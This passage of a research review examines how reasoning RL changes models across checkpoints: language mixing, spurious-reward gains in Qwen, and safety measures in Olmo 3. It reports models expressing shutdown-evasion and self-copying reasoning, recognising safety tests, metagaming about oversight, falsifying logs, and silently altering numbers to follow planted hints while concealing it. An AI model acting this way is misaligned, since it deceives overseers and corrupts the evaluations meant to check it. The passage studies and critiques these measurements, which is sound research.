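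The account fits the larger experiments reasonably well. MBPP's weak tests accept different wrong programs for different problems, while tampering worked on every Countdown-Code puzzle. A response that satisfies a constraint but ignores the request could also earn reward on many instruction-following prompts, so the instruction-following reward seems more vulnerable than one that compares each math answer with its own reference.

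## Why do models start mixing languages during RL?

A reward for correct answers doesn't depend on the language of the reasoning, so a model isn't penalized for switching out of the language of the question. If responses that mix languages are correct more often, RL makes them more common. The best direct evidence for this comes from a small distilled model, but it is much less clear whether the same thing happens in zero RL.

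### Switching, drift and collapse

A model may switch languages purposefully, for example by using an English technical term in a Chinese solution. Its whole response may instead drift into a language that dominated its training. Or training may break down and leave incoherent text in several languages, as happened with SimpleRL-Zoo's Mistral-7B. A log can easily confuse these cases. Take three invented responses of 1,000 words to a Chinese question:

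| Response | Words in Chinese | Language switches |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese with 10 single English terms | 99% | 20 |
| English throughout | 0% | 0 |
| Gibberish that changes between four languages every 5 words | about 25% | 199 |

A detector for language switches flags the technical terms and the gibberish but misses the response written entirely in English. The share of Chinese words shows the drift but barely changes with the technical terms. Checking the clip ratio and reading some of the responses helps to recognize a collapse.

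Averages add a further complication. Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, label the language of each line, average the shares $p_\ell$ of each language over a dataset, and calculate the entropy

$$H = -\sum_\ell p_\ell \log p_\ell$$

If a model answers every Arabic question entirely in English, the entropy is 0, the same as if it had answered them all in Arabic. If it answers half of them in Arabic and half in English, the entropy is as high as if every response were an even mixture of the two.

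A low language-consistency score can mean that a model mixes languages or that it has abandoned the training language altogether. In *Beyond English-Centric Training* (2025), models trained with RL on Chinese or German questions ended with 0.0% consistency in their training language, while SFT on Chinese gave 99.7%. The score presumably counts only responses written entirely in the training language, since one of the German examples mixes German with English, so the 0.0% could reflect either behavior.

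### Mixing across the Tina checkpoints

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, tested successive checkpoints of Tina-Open-RS1 on English questions from MATH-500. Tina's LoRA training starts from a 1.5B model distilled from R1, so this isn't zero RL. A quarter of the responses already mixed languages before the first update.

| Step | Mixed responses | Average score, mixed | Average score, one language |
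|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0% | 0.438 | 0.281 |
| 400 | 65.6% | 0.524 | 0.386 |
| 600 | 57.8% | 0.662 | 0.407 |
| 800 | 73.4% | 0.681 | 0.441 |
| 1,200 | 85.9% | 0.555 | 0.611 |
| 1,800 | 100% | 0.688 | – |
| 2,400 | 100% | 0.688 | – |

The 100% figure may make the language mixing seem more extensive than it was. The detector removes mathematical notation and records a switch wherever the text changes between Chinese characters and words in Latin letters, so one Chinese character in a long English response is enough. For other models, Li and colleagues also report how often the model switched and how much of the text was in the other language, but for Tina they give only the share of mixed responses. By step 1,800, the model may have been reasoning largely in Chinese or only using an occasional Chinese word.

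The starting level is also surprisingly high, given that two larger models distilled from R1 gave no mixed responses to English questions. Sampling settings may explain part of the difference, because the larger models always chose the most likely token, whereas a run that compares responses to the same question needs some randomness. Model size could also matter.

The samples were small. The published averages are consistent with either 64 or 128 responses per checkpoint, so the score gap at step 0 is only about 1 to 1.6 standard errors. The mixed-language responses scored higher at all of the first four checkpoints, which is stronger evidence than the gap at any single checkpoint.

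### How a correctness reward can favor mixing

Suppose a share $m$ of the responses in a group are mixed, with an average reward of $r_{mix}$, and the rest have an average of $r_{one}$. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the average advantage of a mixed response is

$$r_{mix} - \big[m\,r_{mix} + (1-m)\,r_{one}\big] = (1-m)(r_{mix} - r_{one})$$

At step 0 this is $0.75 \times 0.157 \approx +0.118$, and for responses in one language it is −0.039. The update makes the mixed responses more likely, although no rule mentions language. If each update multiplies a response's probability by $1 + \eta A$, as in the earlier calculation for length, the mixed share changes by

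$$\Delta m = \eta\, m(1-m)(r_{mix} - r_{one})$$

A weak push toward mixing languages is enough. For the share of mixed responses to rise from 25% to 86% in 1,200 steps, the odds of a mixed response have to grow by only about 0.24% per step.

The formula also shows why mixing could be hard to reverse. When every response in a group is mixed, $1-m$ is 0, and there is no single-language response to reinforce. Even if English-only reasoning had become more accurate by step 1,800, the model would rarely have sampled it.

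The mechanism doesn't fit the whole run. At step 1,200, single-language responses scored higher than mixed ones, so the reward should have reduced mixing, but by step 1,800 mixing had reached 100%. The difference in scores could easily be noise, since the higher average comes from only 9 or 18 responses and one more wrong answer would have eliminated it. Or the model may have kept drifting toward mixing for some other reason, with no penalty to stop it.

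The advantages Li and colleagues report also differ from those GRPO uses. They describe the comparison as being within groups, but the advantages in their table equal the differences from a single average for the whole checkpoint. GRPO compares only responses to the same question. For example, a model might solve an easy question 80% of the time and a hard one 20% of the time, whatever language it uses. If it mixes languages in 75% of its responses to the easy question and 25% of those to the hard one, mixed responses will be correct 65% of the time and the others 35%. But for each question, mixed and unmixed responses would be equally accurate on average, so GRPO wouldn't favor mixing.

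In QwQ-32B-Preview, language mixing increased with response length, and harder questions got longer responses. If Tina behaves the same way, pooling the questions would understate the benefit of mixing. Calculating the gap separately for each question would show whether it does.

Language consistency also deteriorated gradually in a second run, in which DeepSeek trained R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with RL and nothing in the reward discouraged mixing. *DeepSeek-R1* doesn't compare the rewards of mixed and unmixed responses, so we can't tell whether mixing increased because mixed responses earned higher rewards.

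### Which stage of training introduces mixing?

Li and colleagues also compared finished models from two families on Chinese and English versions of MATH-500. The last two columns give the share of questions on which the model switched languages.

| Model | Latest kind of training | Chinese questions | English questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Pretraining | 14.8% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT and human feedback | 8.8% | 0.0% |
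| QwQ-32B-Preview | Reasoning RL | 77.4% | 0.6% |
| QwQ-32B | Reasoning RL | 29.2% | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | Pretraining | 32.2% | 4.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | SFT and human feedback | 8.4% | 0.4% |
| R1-Zero | Zero RL | 10.9% | 0.0% |
| R1 | SFT and reasoning RL | 27.1% | 0.0% |

They identify reasoning RL as the critical stage but call this claim preliminary, because most of the RL models had also been through other training. SFT can introduce mixing by itself. Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on R1's outputs raised the average entropy from 0.07 to 0.23 in a 70B Llama model and from 0.17 to 0.26 in a 32B Qwen model. Some switches are stock phrases, such as ending a Chinese solution with "Final Answer" in English, which a model could have picked up from example responses.

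R1-Zero is the only zero-RL model in the table, and it mixed less than R1. That contradicts DeepSeek's description of R1-Zero as the model with the mixing problem. Li and colleagues suggest that always choosing the most likely token may have hidden some of the mixing. The two models may also mix differently. R1-Zero averaged about 2 switches per mixed response and R1 about 16, yet R1-Zero wrote more of its text in the other language (0.82% against 0.38%). It may have switched rarely but stayed in the other language longer, or answered a few questions entirely in English, which the switch count would not include.

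Comparing R1-Zero with its base model doesn't show whether RL increased mixing, because DeepSeek-V3-Base often rambled about irrelevant things. Intermediate checkpoints would be better evidence, but nobody seems to have published measurements of mixing across the checkpoints of a zero-RL run. Olmo 3 RL-Zero's checkpoints could be used for this. The measurements should cover how much of each response is in another language, as well as whether it contains a switch. They should also use questions in more than one language, since English questions produced almost no mixing in most of the models above.

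### Does mixing help?

Li and colleagues tested whether language mixing affects accuracy by blocking QwQ-32B-Preview from choosing tokens in one of the languages. When they forced it to answer Chinese questions only in Chinese, its accuracy on MATH-500 fell by 5.6 percentage points ($p = 0.0017$). The same restriction improved its accuracy on Gaokao Cloze, a set of 118 fill-in-the-blank questions from China's college entrance exam.

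The drop in MATH-500 accuracy also has more than one possible cause. Blocking tokens can disrupt a response by ruling out the word the model was about to write, and the researchers acknowledge that the restriction itself may reduce performance. The restriction also forces the model to reason entirely in Chinese, which may be its weaker language for these problems. That could lower accuracy even if alternating between languages had no benefit.

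They then tested individual language switches. They blocked a switch the model was about to make, or forced one where it could plausibly have continued in either language, and generated the rest of the response with and without the switch. On Gaokao Cloze, the switch made no difference to whether the answer was correct in about 76% of the 2,670 cases, helped in 14% and hurt in 10%. Some of these effects are probably accidental, because any small change to a response can alter its ending. Replacing a word with a synonym in the same language would show how many.

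The researchers also trained a small network to predict from the model's activations whether a language switch would help, and used it to block or force switches. Accuracy rose by an average of 1.62 points on MATH-500 and 2.92 on Gaokao Cloze over five random splits of the questions. The gains varied a lot between splits (the standard deviations were 1.01 and 2.12), but they suggest that the model's default switching wasn't optimal.

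For questions in other languages, moving to a dominant language can help much more. Wang and colleagues restricted which scripts R1-distilled models could use when reasoning through logic puzzles. For Hindi questions, reasoning in Latin script raised accuracy by 44% to 115% relative to the unrestricted model. For English, French and Chinese questions, accuracy was highest in the question's own script and about the same as without the restriction. Latin script also predominated in the models' intermediate layers for Hindi questions, and Hindi's own script appeared only in the last layers. Rewarding correct answers would plausibly push such models away from Hindi, but this is drift into a stronger language, not evidence that alternating between languages is useful.

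*Think Multilingual, Not Harder* separates these features of mixing more carefully. In it, Lin and Jurgens (2026) collected about 7,000 responses from 15 models to questions in 18 languages, a dataset they call CORE. They had a language model rate whether each switch used terms with the right meaning, and they measured density as the probability that the next token is in a different language:

$$I = \frac{\text{number of switches}}{n - 1}$$

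where $n$ is the number of tokens. If a response of 1,000 tokens is half Chinese and half English, $I$ is about 0.001 with a single switch in the middle and about 0.1 with a switch every 10 tokens.

In CORE, accurate switching was associated with correct answers, but the density of switching had no significant effect. Dense switching was associated with wrong answers only in a second dataset of 80,532 responses from three models and 120 fine-tuned versions. In that dataset, a more even balance of languages was also associated with correct answers, which suggests that long passages in each language work better than constant alternation. Responses mainly in English were more likely to be correct than those mainly in the language of the question. If a response in the original language had a 50% chance of being correct, the estimate for English would be about 61%.

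As with reflection, these are only associations, even though the analysis adjusts for the model and the difficulty of the question. A model may switch back and forth because it is already stuck. Li and colleagues describe something similar in QwQ-32B-Preview, which sometimes changed languages completely when it got stuck and often still failed.

### What does a penalty for mixing cost?

To make R1 more readable, DeepSeek added a reward for language consistency:

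$$r_{language} = \frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words}}$$

GRPO can turn this small penalty into a large difference in advantage, because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group. A response with 5% foreign words loses only 0.05. But if all 8 responses to a question are correct and 4 of them contain 5% foreign words, the consistent ones get an advantage of +1 and the mixed ones get −1. The same happens if all 8 are wrong. When a group contains both correct and wrong responses, the reward for correctness dominates and language matters much less.

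In the experiment with R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, this reward kept language consistency stable. Performance stayed comparable in mathematics and fell slightly in coding. A slight loss in one of two areas is weak evidence that mixing helps reasoning, though later papers often cite the result that way. Wang and colleagues still found mixing in R1, especially on French questions, so the reward didn't eliminate it in the full-size model.

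NVIDIA used a stricter rule for its Nemotron-Cascade models, which had also been through SFT before RL. *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the mathematics stage, any response with tokens from another language got a reward of −1, even if its answer was correct. NVIDIA also removed non-English questions because they increase mixing. In the coding stage, a penalty of −1 hurt performance, so a mixed response got 0, the same as a wrong program.

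They suggest that a reward of −1 for mixing languages encouraged wrong answers in a single language. If 4 of 8 programs mix languages and the other 4 are wrong but in a single language, the rewards are −1 and 0, so the single-language programs get an advantage of +1 and become more likely. If both rewards were 0, the group would have no effect on training. This fits the result, but they offer it only as a likely explanation. They compared two penalties, so the result doesn't show what coding performance would have been without one.

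How much a penalty on language mixing hurts performance probably depends on which language the model has to stay in. In *Beyond English-Centric Training*, making models stay in the language of the question significantly reduced their performance. In one German example, the unrestricted model mixed in English and solved the problem, while the model restricted to German made logical errors and got it wrong.

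## Do safety-relevant tendencies rise or fall across checkpoints?

Rewarding a model for correct answers may change how it responds to harmful requests or the prospect of being shut down, even though the reward doesn't depend on those responses. The same training can also change the language the model reasons in. Only a few studies have measured the safety-relevant changes in open models, and most of them use Olmo 3.

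### Instrumental reasoning in Olmo 3 Think

Instrumental convergence is the hypothesis that capable agents with very different goals tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources, because these help with almost any goal. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) tested whether RL makes a model more likely to express this kind of reasoning. They ran 16 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B Think on InstrumentalEval, a benchmark of 76 prompts about evading shutdown, hacking, self-copying, deception and similar behaviors. GPT-4o scored each response from 0 to 1, and responses that scored at least 0.5 counted as instrumental. The table shows 11 of the 16 checkpoints.

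| Checkpoint | Instrumental responses (of 76) | Rate | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 19 | 25.0% | 0.303 |
| After DPO | 29 | 38.2% | 0.387 |
| RL step 100 | 28 | 36.8% | 0.366 |
| RL step 200 | 35 | 46.1% | 0.420 |
| RL step 275 | 29 | 38.2% | 0.388 |
| RL step 450 | 27 | 35.5% | 0.364 |
| RL step 600 | 24 | 31.6% | 0.339 |
| RL step 800 | 17 | 22.4% | 0.287 |
| RL step 1,050 | 14 | 18.4% | 0.272 |
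| RL step 1,375 | 13 | 17.1% | 0.255 |
| Final | 9 | 11.8% | 0.224 |

Comparing only the SFT and final models would show a fall from 25.0% to 11.8%, but not the 13-point rise after DPO or the long period of RL in which the rate stayed high. If Ai2 had stopped training at step 450, the same comparison would have shown an increase.

### How well the rise and fall hold up

The fall between SFT and the final model is reasonably well supported. The abstract gives p = 0.015 for a paired t-test and 0.03 for a Wilcoxon test, while the body of the paper gives 0.009 and 0.02. Both tests are also one-sided, so they look only for a decrease. An exact sign test avoids these problems because anyone can compute it from the published counts. Between SFT and the final model, 13 prompts stopped producing an instrumental response and 3 started. If each of the 16 changes were equally likely to go either way,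 the chance of a split at least this uneven would be

$$p = 2 \times \frac{\binom{16}{0} + \binom{16}{1} + \binom{16}{2} + \binom{16}{3}}{2^{16}} = \frac{2 \times 697}{65{,}536} \approx 0.02$$

RL started from the DPO model, though, so that model is the better baseline for measuring RL's effect. Alparslan and colleagues don't report how many prompts changed between DPO and the final model, but the totals are enough to work out the least favorable case, in which none of the 29 prompts flagged after DPO are among the 9 flagged at the end. The behavior would then have disappeared on 29 prompts and appeared on 9, and a sign test would still give p ≈ 0.002. The decline during RL is therefore better supported than the paper's headline comparison.

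The evidence for an early rise during RL is much weaker. Step 200 is the highest of 13 intermediate readings, and it has only 6 more instrumental responses than the DPO model. The nine RL checkpoints from step 50 to step 450 average 38.0%, almost exactly the DPO model's 38.2%. The count rose by 9 in the 25 steps before the peak and fell by 6 by the next checkpoint, which looks a lot like noise around a flat level. The paper's regression doesn't strengthen the case, because its breakpoint at step 200 was presumably chosen after seeing the curve. A more cautious reading is that DPO raised the rate, and RL left it about the same for several hundred steps and then lowered it. Even the rise after DPO isn't certain, since 18 prompts gained the behavior and 8 lost it (p ≈ 0.08).

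All of these calculations assume that GPT-4o's labels are right. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored the same responses, and the two judges agreed on 75.0% of them after SFT, 55.3% at the peak and 88.2% at the end. Gemini apparently scored nearly everything 0. After SFT and at the end, agreement is exactly 100% minus the rate at which GPT-4o flagged responses, as we would expect if Gemini had flagged nothing, and the average gap between the judges' scores equals GPT-4o's average score. At the peak, GPT-4o left 41 responses unflagged and the judges agreed on 42. Alparslan and colleagues instead suggest that agreement was highest at the end because the final outputs are easier to classify consistently.

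Gemini may have been far stricter, or its scores may have failed to record. Either way, agreement rose at the end only because GPT-4o flagged fewer responses, so Gemini's scores don't confirm the trajectory. Human labels for responses from the DPO, step 200 and final checkpoints would help a lot, particularly because a judge's error rate can change with the text it scores.

The 1,024-token limit on responses is another serious problem, because the Think model averaged 10,000 or more tokens in training. The benchmark's prompts may call for shorter responses than math problems do, but GPT-4o probably often received only the beginning of the reasoning. If later checkpoints restate the task at greater length before considering what to do, the measured rate would fall even if the eventual plan stayed the same. The paper doesn't report what share of responses hit the limit.

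Some prompts also invite the behavior they test for. In one, the model is organizing a climate conference that skeptics might disrupt, and it is asked for any steps that humans may not immediately notice. A model that complies may be following instructions rather than pursuing a goal of its own. Alparslan and colleagues tried to remove any effect of harmful wording from the scores mathematically. The average at every checkpoint stayed the same to three decimal places. That would happen automatically if the software subtracted the averages first and restored them afterwards, so this control may have been unable to detect an effect of wording.

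The 32B Think model also had a lower rate after RL (22.4%) than after SFT (35.5%). Between the two, 17 prompts lost the behavior and 7 gained it (sign test, p ≈ 0.06). This mildly supports the decline at a second model size, but no checkpoints between these endpoints were measured.

### Harmful requests

*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern around DPO. The study measured how often the final answers of 7B Olmo 3 models gave substantive help with harmful requests from two safety benchmarks.

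| Model | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Think, after SFT | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think, after RL | 7.6% | 15.3% |
| Instruct, after SFT | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct, after RL | 3.9% | 9.8% |

DPO raised the unsafe rate on SORRY-Bench in both the Think and Instruct models, and RL then lowered it. The two studies use different prompts and judges, so their agreement makes it more plausible that the rise on InstrumentalEval after DPO was real. The net effect of DPO and RL is less clear, because Think ended slightly safer than its SFT version on one benchmark and slightly less safe on the other.

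The RL-Zero models differ much more from each other. On SORRY-Bench, the unsafe rate was 55.7% after training on general chat, 35.1% after math, 25.7% after code and 10.3% after instruction following. These models started from the same base, so the training problems and rewards evidently matter a lot. The instruction-following model may not have learned to refuse, since a response that satisfies a prompt's constraints but ignores the harmful request would also count as safe. Latif and colleagues tested only released endpoints, so their results can't show when during RL any of these rates changed.

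### Evaluation awareness

Safety scores can also improve because a model more often recognizes safety prompts as tests. In *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3*, Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026) studied how often models say in their reasoning that they are being tested. They were following up a finding by Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute that Olmo 3.1 32B Think says this about twice as often as Olmo 3 32B Think. The only difference between the two models is that Olmo 3.1 had about three more weeks of RL, which Ettinger and colleagues credit with a 20-point gain on IFBench.

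Bharadwaj and Kirk sampled 8 responses to each of 444 harmful or adversarial prompts and had a language model flag any reasoning that considered whether the prompt might be a test. The share of flagged responses was high during SFT, dropped sharply after DPO and rose again during RL. Over ten RL checkpoints, from step 50 to step 2,300, it increased about 1.5-fold on average and 2- to 2.5-fold on Fortress, the most realistic of their five benchmarks. Longer reasoning could explain some of the increase, because they counted flagged responses rather than the number of such remarks per 1,000 tokens.

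The SFT data may explain the high rate at that stage. Of DeepSeek-R1's example responses to 6,735 safety prompts, 21% mentioned a possible test. For the same prompts, the rate was 8% in the preferred DPO responses and 1.6% in the rejected ones. Bharadwaj and Kirk suggest that DPO lowered the rate because most of the preferred responses don't mention a test.

This explanation is unconvincing, because DPO trains on the difference between the two responses. If the remarks occurred independently, about 7.9% of pairs would have one only in the preferred response and 1.5% only in the rejected response. Taken alone, that should make the remarks more common. DPO must have reduced them through something else that distinguishes the responses, such as style. (The examples also came from the datasets for the 7B model, while the checkpoints were 32B.)

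The increase during RL is harder to explain because Ai2 didn't release the rollouts, so researchers can't check whether responses that mentioned a test earned more reward. On Fortress prompts where only some responses mentioned a test, the ones that did were more likely to refuse. The gap in refusal rates seemed to widen during RL, but it varied a lot between checkpoints.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) tested the same stages with different prompts and a stricter judge, which scored awareness from 0 to 3. The table shows the share of responses that scored above 0.

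| Model | Base | SFT | DPO | Think |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 3.2% |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.9% | 3.4% | 3.8% | 6.1% |

The 32B model again shows an increase during RL, but no drop after DPO. Almost all of the increase since the base model comes from responses scored 1, meaning "weak or ambiguous". Scores of 2 or 3 made up 0.13% of the 32B Think model's responses, compared with 0.53% for the base model. Both studies therefore show that RL made some kind of remark about testing more common at 32B, but they don't both show that the model clearly recognized a test more often.

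Heidari and colleagues also looked for a direction in the models' activations that separates evaluation prompts from ordinary conversations. The direction changed considerably between the base and SFT models and hardly at all after that. But a prompt's value along it barely predicted whether the model would mention a test. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found similarly weak relationships among several other measures, so a trend in how often a model mentions being tested isn't reliable evidence of a trend in what it can detect.

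cbai-eval-awareness' *OLMo-3-32B SFT* should also be useful, because these remarks seem to first become common during SFT. It is a public replication of the first 100 steps of SFT, with checkpoints every 25 steps.

Explicitly stated evaluation awareness probably can't explain much of the fall on InstrumentalEval if it's about as rare there as in the 7B results above. Running the same judge on the InstrumentalEval responses would be an easy check.

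### A closed run for comparison

In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported the best-known increase in evaluation awareness, from 2% to 20.6% during part of o3's RL training. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn describes these as figures for an early and a late checkpoint of the same run. OpenAI hasn't released those checkpoints, so outsiders can't test them with another judge or different prompts.

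In a later post on OpenAI's research blog, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) explain that this training came before any safety training and didn't include alignment environments. The increase occurred only on alignment tests, and the rate stayed at zero on capability tests. They also tracked "metagaming", a broader category that includes any reasoning about grading or oversight from outside the scenario, and found that it increased on both kinds of test. In one environment it rose steadily while reasoning length stayed about the same, so longer reasoning can't fully explain the increase. The open Olmo 3 results would be more convincing with a similar check.

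More metagaming didn't consistently come with better or worse behavior. In a test about falsifying survey answers, the rate of misaligned actions fluctuated during RL but ended near where it started. In another, about falsifying logs, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% between the end of this RL stage and deployment, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the model learned to act well for better reasons or just stopped writing the reasoning down. Alparslan and colleagues acknowledge the same ambiguity in the low final rate on InstrumentalEval.

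### How informative the written reasoning remains

Whether a model writes down what influenced its answer can itself change during RL. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, trained Qwen3-4B and a 1.5B model distilled from R1 for 800 steps on several kinds of problems. They added hints to test questions and had another model read the reasoning to judge whether the hint had affected the answer. Their score is

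$$\text{monitorability} = \text{TPR} \times \text{TNR}$$

where TPR is the share of affected answers that the monitor catches and TNR is the share of unaffected ones that it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 75% gets 0.6, while one that flags everything gets 0.

The score mostly improved early and then leveled off or declined. With math problems, it rose by 0.11 within the first 300 steps and then fell by 0.04. With a mixture of all the problem types, it rose by 0.15 and then by another 0.09. But both changes are measured from the highest score in the first 300 steps, which exaggerates the early rise and makes the later change look worse, as with step 200 on InstrumentalEval.

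Higher accuracy didn't reliably come with more informative reasoning. Training Qwen3-4B on science problems made its reasoning less informative on code questions. The study also includes tests of sycophancy and deliberate underperformance, but they measure how well a monitor can spot these behaviors, not how often they occur.

Dhoot's *Where does hint following and concealment arise* tested Olmo 3 on 100 questions that the base model could often solve, with wrong answers planted in the metadata. The SFT model followed the hint most often but was the least likely to conceal its influence, doing so in 43% of the responses that followed it. After DPO, this share rose above 50%, and the model often silently changed numbers or dropped minus signs to reach the planted answer. RL made the model less likely to follow the hint but barely changed the share of hint-following responses that concealed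 it.

Like the share of passing programs that exploit their tests, this share can rise because the other responses become rarer. But a rise from 43% to 50% for this reason alone would require a 14% drop in hint-following, all of it among the open responses. Dhoot found only a slight drop in hint-following after DPO, so this probably explains only part of the rise. Dhoot also tested only the end of each stage, and so would have missed a temporary improvement during RL like the one Xiong and colleagues found with math problems.

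## How representative are these runs of reasoning RL in general?

Most of the open runs started from Qwen models, trained on English mathematics and were not repeated, so their results may partly reflect the model family, the kind of problem or chance. The clearest warning is that Qwen models improved in some experiments even when their rewards were unrelated to whether their answers were correct.

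### Qwen models and spurious rewards

Six of SimpleRL-Zoo's ten base models are Qwen2.5 models, as are all of those in Open-Reasoner-Zero and DAPO. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters by training ten models with GRPO on the same math problems and changing only the reward. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which started at 49.4% on MATH-500.

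| Reward | What earns a 1 | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The known answer | +29.1 points |
| Majority vote | The untrained model's most common answer out of 64 | +27.1 |
| Incorrect | A common answer of the untrained model that is wrong | +24.1 |
| Random | A coin toss | +21.4 |
| Format | Any answer in a LaTeX box | +13.8 |

Random rewards also improved performance when only 30% or even 0.1% of responses received a reward of 1, though the speed varied. On AIME 2024, random and incorrect rewards each added 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for correct ones. The gap was much clearer on AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than any of the models' training data. There, rewards other than the correct ones changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

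Spurious rewards rarely helped the Llama and OLMo 2 models, and sometimes made them worse. Shao and colleagues found the same pattern with two published training methods, one that rewards agreement with the model's own majority answer and one that trains on a single problem. Both methods improved Qwen models as much as correct rewards did, but often didn't improve other models. So when a method improves a Qwen model, its reward may have contributed little to the improvement.

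The obvious explanation is that a model that is usually right will usually receive its random rewards for right answers. But GRPO compares responses within a group. If 6 of 8 responses are correct and the rewards are coin tosses, on average 3 correct responses get a 1 and the other 3 get a 0. More generally, a random advantage $A$ is independent of the response $o$, so without clipping the expected update is

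$$\mathbb{E}[A\,\nabla \log \pi(o)] = \mathbb{E}[A]\;\mathbb{E}[\nabla \log \pi(o)] = 0$$

The gains must come from something else: the model, the algorithm, the benchmark or chance.

### Memorized benchmark problems

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, argue that Qwen had already seen the test problems. They gave each model the first 60% of a problem and checked whether it could reproduce the rest word for word.

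| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

This is strong evidence that the older benchmarks were in Qwen's training data. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems. If it had recalled only the questions and then solved them at its usual rate of up to about 69%, it would have got roughly 38% right. Its training data therefore probably included many of the solutions too, although near-exact reconstructions of a question could account for some of the difference.

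Wu and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on newly generated arithmetic expressions, which it couldn't have memorized. Correct rewards gave steady gains, random rewards made training unstable and didn't reliably improve the model, and rewarding wrong answers quickly damaged it. They conclude that the earlier gains came from contamination rather than strong mathematical ability.

That conclusion is a bit too strong, because long arithmetic expressions differ from MATH-500 problems in other ways besides being new. A habit that helps on competition problems, such as setting up the solution in code, may help little when the question already spells out the calculation. The result does show that random rewards aren't a general way to improve Qwen's mathematics.

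Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for memorization inside the model. In checkpoints of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on incorrect rewards, the probability assigned to MATH-500 answers rose, while the probability of the full text, including the question, fell. In Llama and OLMo 2, both fell. Copying activations from the trained model into the base model, one layer at a time, restored many of the newly correct answers at layers 18–20, but the effect dropped sharply at layer 21. Scaling the activity of some neurons in this region raised or lowered performance on contaminated benchmarks.

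This supports the idea that training made stored answers easier to retrieve. But Yan and colleagues treated every question that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked. If some of these answers improved because the model stopped repeating itself or switched to code, their search would lead them to attribute those changes to memorization too. A better test would choose the leaked questions by checking, before training, whether the model could recall them from a partial prompt. Yan and colleagues found the same signs of contamination in Qwen3-8B, so moving to a newer Qwen model doesn't necessarily avoid the problem.

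### Existing habits and badly chosen prompts

Shao and colleagues emphasize a different cause. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python in 65.0% of its MATH-500 responses. It had no way to run the code, so it wrote the output itself. On a question about the distance between two points, it gave 10.816653826391969 as the code's output and correctly concluded that the answer was $3\sqrt{13}$.

Responses with code were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. (One table gives 35.0% for the rest, but only 28.0% is consistent with the model's overall score of 49.4%.) Under random rewards, the share with code eventually rose to 95.6%. If the accuracy of each type of response had stayed the same, this shift alone would have raised the overall score to

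$$0.956 \times 60.9\% + 0.044 \times 28.0\% \approx 59.5\%$$

That is a gain of about 10 points, nearly half the gain from random rewards. This estimate is rough because the model may have used code mostly on problems suited to code.

Prompting experiments give evidence that code use affects scores. Making Qwen2.5-Math-7B begin its responses with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same sentence lowered the score of the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B from 41.6% to 22.2% and that of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%. Qwen2.5-7B already used code in 92.2% of its responses but did better without it, and nearly all of its gains from RL came from problems on which it stopped using code. So even within the Qwen family, one model did better with more code and another with less.

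But code can't be the whole explanation. When Shao and colleagues rewarded only responses without Python, the gain from format rewards disappeared, but incorrect rewards still improved MATH-500 scores. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that spurious rewards helped Llama on Operation and Counterfactual tasks, although Llama almost never reasoned in code before or after training.

The size of the gains also depends on the starting prompt. Wu and colleagues found that much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent improvement only brought it back to the accuracy it had without a chat template. Several changes lead to similar scores:

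| Version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| Default prompt, before RL | 49.4% |
| Irrelevant text as the prompt, before RL | about 68.8% |
| No template, before RL | 69.0% |
| After RL with random rewards | 70.8% |
| After RL with correct rewards | 78.5% |

The second row comes from a follow-up post by the same team, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, and the third from Liu and colleagues. The test settings may differ slightly, but random rewards added about 2 points to the best untrained score, and correct rewards added about 9.5. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a similar criticism of several RL papers. They argue that a method credited with improving reasoning should at least beat better prompting, which requires no training.

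Training with random rewards changed behavior as well as scores. Writing Python became much more common, even though the rewards gave it no advantage on average. The same could happen with reflection or language mixing. Repeating a run with random rewards would show whether a behavior increases only when the reward measures correctness.

### Can clipping explain gains from random rewards?

The original version of *Spurious Rewards* left the exact mechanism open, but Shao and colleagues revised the abstract in February 2026 to propose GRPO's clipping as an explanation. Clipping allows much larger probability increases for common tokens than for rare ones, so over many updates it could strengthen whatever the model already tends to do.

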